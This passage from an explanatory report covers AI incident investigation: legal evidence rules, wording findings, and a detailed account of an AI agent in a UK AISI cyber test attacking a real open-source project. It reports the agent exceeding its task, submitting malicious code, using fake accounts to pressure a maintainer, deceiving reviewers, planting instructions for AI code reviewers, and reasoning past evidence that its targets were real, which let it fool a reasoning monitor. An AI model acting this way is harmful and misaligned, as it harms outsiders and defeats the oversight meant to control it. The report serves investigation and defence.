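According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could overcome that finding by describing how the system was trained and showing that its error rate is low. A measured error rate may therefore help more in court than an attractive SHAP chart. The draft has no legal force, but its list is a sensible guide to what an investigator should prepare.

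The draft probably wouldn't cover the microwave answer, because the customer would offer it as the event that caused the damage, not as an expert opinion about trays. It could cover a language model's judgement that passage 12 was malicious if an employee submitted the printout as evidence without understanding how the model worked.

The company might instead claim that the customer faked the screenshot. Under the present Rule 901, the customer needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the screenshot is genuine, and her own testimony would usually be enough. The committee is also working on a Rule 901(c) for fakes made with generative AI. Under that rule, the company would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the customer would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*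 that the possible signs of fabrication under discussion include missing metadata and gaps in the chain of custody. The need for the rule is uncertain, since only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a recording or photograph challenged as a deepfake. In the microwave case, a log whose hashes are stored outside the company would settle the dispute better than either side's testimony.

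### Wording the finding

"The AI relied on a faulty manual" is a poor finding. It mixes what the investigator saw with what she concluded, omits how sure she is, and lets the reader assume that she checked everything. Words such as "decided" and "believed" would make it worse by implying that she knows what the AI intended.

A better finding keeps these parts separate and attaches the confidence to a particular statement, because she may be nearly certain that a passage mattered and have no idea who wrote it. This one uses the invented results from the microwave case, with some further test results added:

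| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Observation | In request r-20931, the assistant told a customer to put a metal tray in the microwave. The hash that the server computed on loading the model matches the signed release. The prompt included passage 12 of the microwave manual, revision 6. In replays of the saved request, dangerous advice appeared in 34 of 200 runs with the passage and 2 of 200 without it. |
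| Inference | Passage 12 made the dangerous answer more likely in this release. It was not necessary for that answer, which also appeared twice without it. |
| Confidence | High that the passage raised the rate. The estimated increase is 16 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 11 to 21, and a harmless passage of the same length did not reproduce it. The tracing method ranked passage 12 first in all 20 repeated runs. In tests, it found 57 of 60 planted passages and wrongly named a passage in 4 of 60 cases without one. Low confidence about which sentence in the passage was responsible, because two methods disagreed. |
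| Not checked | The investigators did not have the base model's training data and cannot say why it sometimes gives this advice without the passage. They have not established who wrote the passage or whether the error was deliberate. They did not test other releases. The model's written reasoning mentions the manual, but they did not rely on it because the developer would not say whether training had penalised such text. |

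## How an AI agent's attack on a software project was investigated

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, failed to do this by the permitted routes and turned to a real, unrelated open-source project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

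AISI wanted to measure the model's full ability, so it deliberately gave the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agent did not break out of its test machine. Its instructions did not tell it to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs they mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with this mistake. The mistake only partly explains the agent's behavior, because the agent also went beyond its task in runs with correct instructions.

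### Finding the runs that mattered

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff noticed the attack on the morning of 28 July, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The testing team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring. Monitoring the test itself could have caught the agent sooner, but AISI had none in place.

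AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which covered seven models. It scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts read them. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The 21% rate (nine out of 43) isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. The messages also left some of the evidence on GitHub rather than on AISI's machines. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. Investigators should copy such material before it is removed.

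AISI also looked for similar behaviour in older tests. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

#### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing files for the independent evaluator METR, its staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had left out, including one of a fourth incident, from January.

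In September, Anthropic described a much wider search of 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those; at a minute each, one person would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

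Finding all four is encouraging but is weak evidence about how much the search missed. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not settle this either, because even if 3,000 in a row were harmless, about 470,000 of the remaining 472 million could still be bad. Planting a few hundred known cases, as in tests of explanation methods, would be more informative.

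A reviewing model can also treat false claims in a transcript as true. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the four incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A second review based only on the agent's actions and their results would avoid the problem.

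### Reconstructing the main run

The transcript of the GitHub attack contained the agent's actions, the results it received and its written reasoning. Two features of such transcripts can mislead an investigator.

When a long run no longer fits in the model's context, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full study of the attack, reports that the summary referred to real people as "personas" and to parts of the real internet as simulated. After compaction, the agent received those descriptions as if they were established facts. An investigator who had logged only the original instructions would not have known this.

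Summaries of the agent's reasoning, which some developers supply instead of the full text, can also mislead investigators. The summary of the GitHub run included a refusal to continue, although the agent carried on. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusal came from a separate model, which wrote the summaries and had refused to summarise the material. They saw the same thing in 15% to 45% of their replays, depending on the model. Anyone who had only the summaries might have reported that the agent objected to the attack.

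With the full text, investigators could follow the order of events. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent tried permitted methods first, then guessed that the target network used software from GitHub and looked for a suitable project. It never properly checked whether the project was connected to the test. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again.

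### Replaying the attack with different facts

The agent's reasoning often described the maintainer as part of the exercise. If that was why it attacked, telling it that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replay:

1. They took the transcript up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code, and had the software produce its usual summary.
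2. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the public internet.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model, with no internet access, made up realistic results for each action, so nothing reached the real project.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

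They ran 225 replays for each model, 25 at each of nine levels ranging from no clarifications to all 16. They added the clarifications in random combinations, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more of them but not the effect of each one. To find out which clarification mattered, an investigator would have to add them one at a time.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every replay. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which told the agent to leave the maintainer alone and undo what it had already done. The agent still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

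The replays are therefore strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that the agent attacked only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. They also suggest that a direct order works better than telling the agent about its target, but the order still failed 12% of the time, which makes it a poor safeguard.

Five of the other six models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The mismatch between the models' answers and actions depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

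#### The reasons the model gave

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real, and counted how often each appeared. These are some of them, with the figures for Mythos 5:

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Human developers use these assistants too |
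| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers mention them |
| The test must have a solution | 34% | It assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because Mythos 5 used these invalid arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. All the invalid arguments also supported carrying on. In another experiment, the researchers questioned the model after every turn of an attack. As the attack went on, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although in 18 of the 25 runs the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. The researchers had a grading model judge that evidence from the actions and results alone, without the agent's reasoning.

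They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", a description that is well supported. They also suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, but they acknowledge that this is a guess because they had little information about the training.

The counts also depend on a grader that was not entirely independent. Claude Opus 5 classified all the answers, ran the simulation, and was one of the models tested. A different grader, checked against answers that people had marked, would make the comparison between models more convincing.

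#### What the replays leave open

The replays began after the agent had chosen its target and started to act, so they are better evidence of why it continued than of why it started. Even the edited summary contained the agent's own plan for the attack. The model was therefore given conflicting cues, with "this person is real" above a ranked list of next steps against that person, which may partly explain why the model continued the attack.

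Replay also can't show whether the reasoning led to the attack or only excused it. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) reports that AISI warned of this. The replays changed the facts available to the model. To test the reasoning, an investigator would have to edit it, as in the check on the sentence about the metal tray.

Anthropic did this with an unreleased research model involved in another of the four incidents. That model had stopped attacking a company when it recognised the company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It stopped every time when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never when they inserted one that the target was simulated. At least for that model, the written reasoning could affect what it did next. The low rate of stopping in the unedited replays also shows why a single transcript is weak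 evidence that a model behaves well.

### The evidence each side had

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study. The two organisations had shared their findings while they worked, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams working separately. METR is to carry out an independent review.

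| Evidence | AISI's investigation | Anthropic's October assessment | Anthropic's September assessment of other incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | All 122 runs, with the GitHub attack studied in depth | The GitHub attack and eight other Mythos 5 runs | Three incidents studied in depth |
| Replays with edited text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal activations | None reported | Unclear from press accounts | Yes |
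| Training process | Little information | Anthropic holds the records | Examined, with no single cause found |

Anthropic's replays of the GitHub attack had similar results to AISI's. Tech Times UK reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real. XenoSpectrum adds that the model attacked less when it recognised the harm early. In five of the eight other runs, it had tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

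In the September assessment, Anthropic examined the PyPI incident with a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points in the run, and at 44 of them (19%) the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The activations may have carried doubts that the model's written reasoning left out. However, the tool can invent things, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive. It had more confidence in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience with them.

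A simpler test gave clearer results. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results from the PyPI run one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had said so at only 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but not in the middle of the task. Any investigator who can still run the model can repeat this test without access to its internals.

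In September, Anthropic also corrected its July statement that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

The position of a warning may matter as much as its content. In replays of the PyPI incident, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. AISI's clarifications were in a summary, after which the agent could act for up to 50 turns. This may be why the clarifications had so little effect, although nobody has tested the same warning in both incidents. An operator who relies on a scope rule should repeat it before each risky action or, better, block the action.

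### Why newer models attacked less

To see whether the GitHub attack was a freak event, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
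|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack was too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might carry it out. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of context. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

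Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. In September it reported that adding more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI points out that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well in ordinary use.

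AISI's caution is justified, because neither organisation has separated the two effects. The size of the improvement also varies with the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of a hacking challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. On AISI's challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1% or less. A fairer comparison would need scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests, and AISI says it is working on more realistic simulations.

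### The checks that stopped the code

AISI's controls did not keep the malicious code from reaching the project, so stopping it depended on GitHub and the people who reviewed it. GitHub does not run automated checks on a first-time contributor's proposal until a maintainer approves them. According to Red Sky Alliance, this gave the reviewer the chance to catch the code. A member of the public grew suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected it despite the messages from the fake accounts.

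AISI considers several of the cases it found close calls because stopping them depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's pipeline could have built and signed it like any other change, as LiteLLM's did in October. The agent had no stolen credentials, so the need for a person's approval was still an obstacle.

Small projects can make that approval harder to win by persuasion. Maintainers can require a second maintainer to approve a newcomer's first change, and they can ignore support from accounts with no history, since one agent can create several. They also need to restrict the permissions of any AI assistant that reads proposals, because Mythos 5 tried to influence these assistants too.
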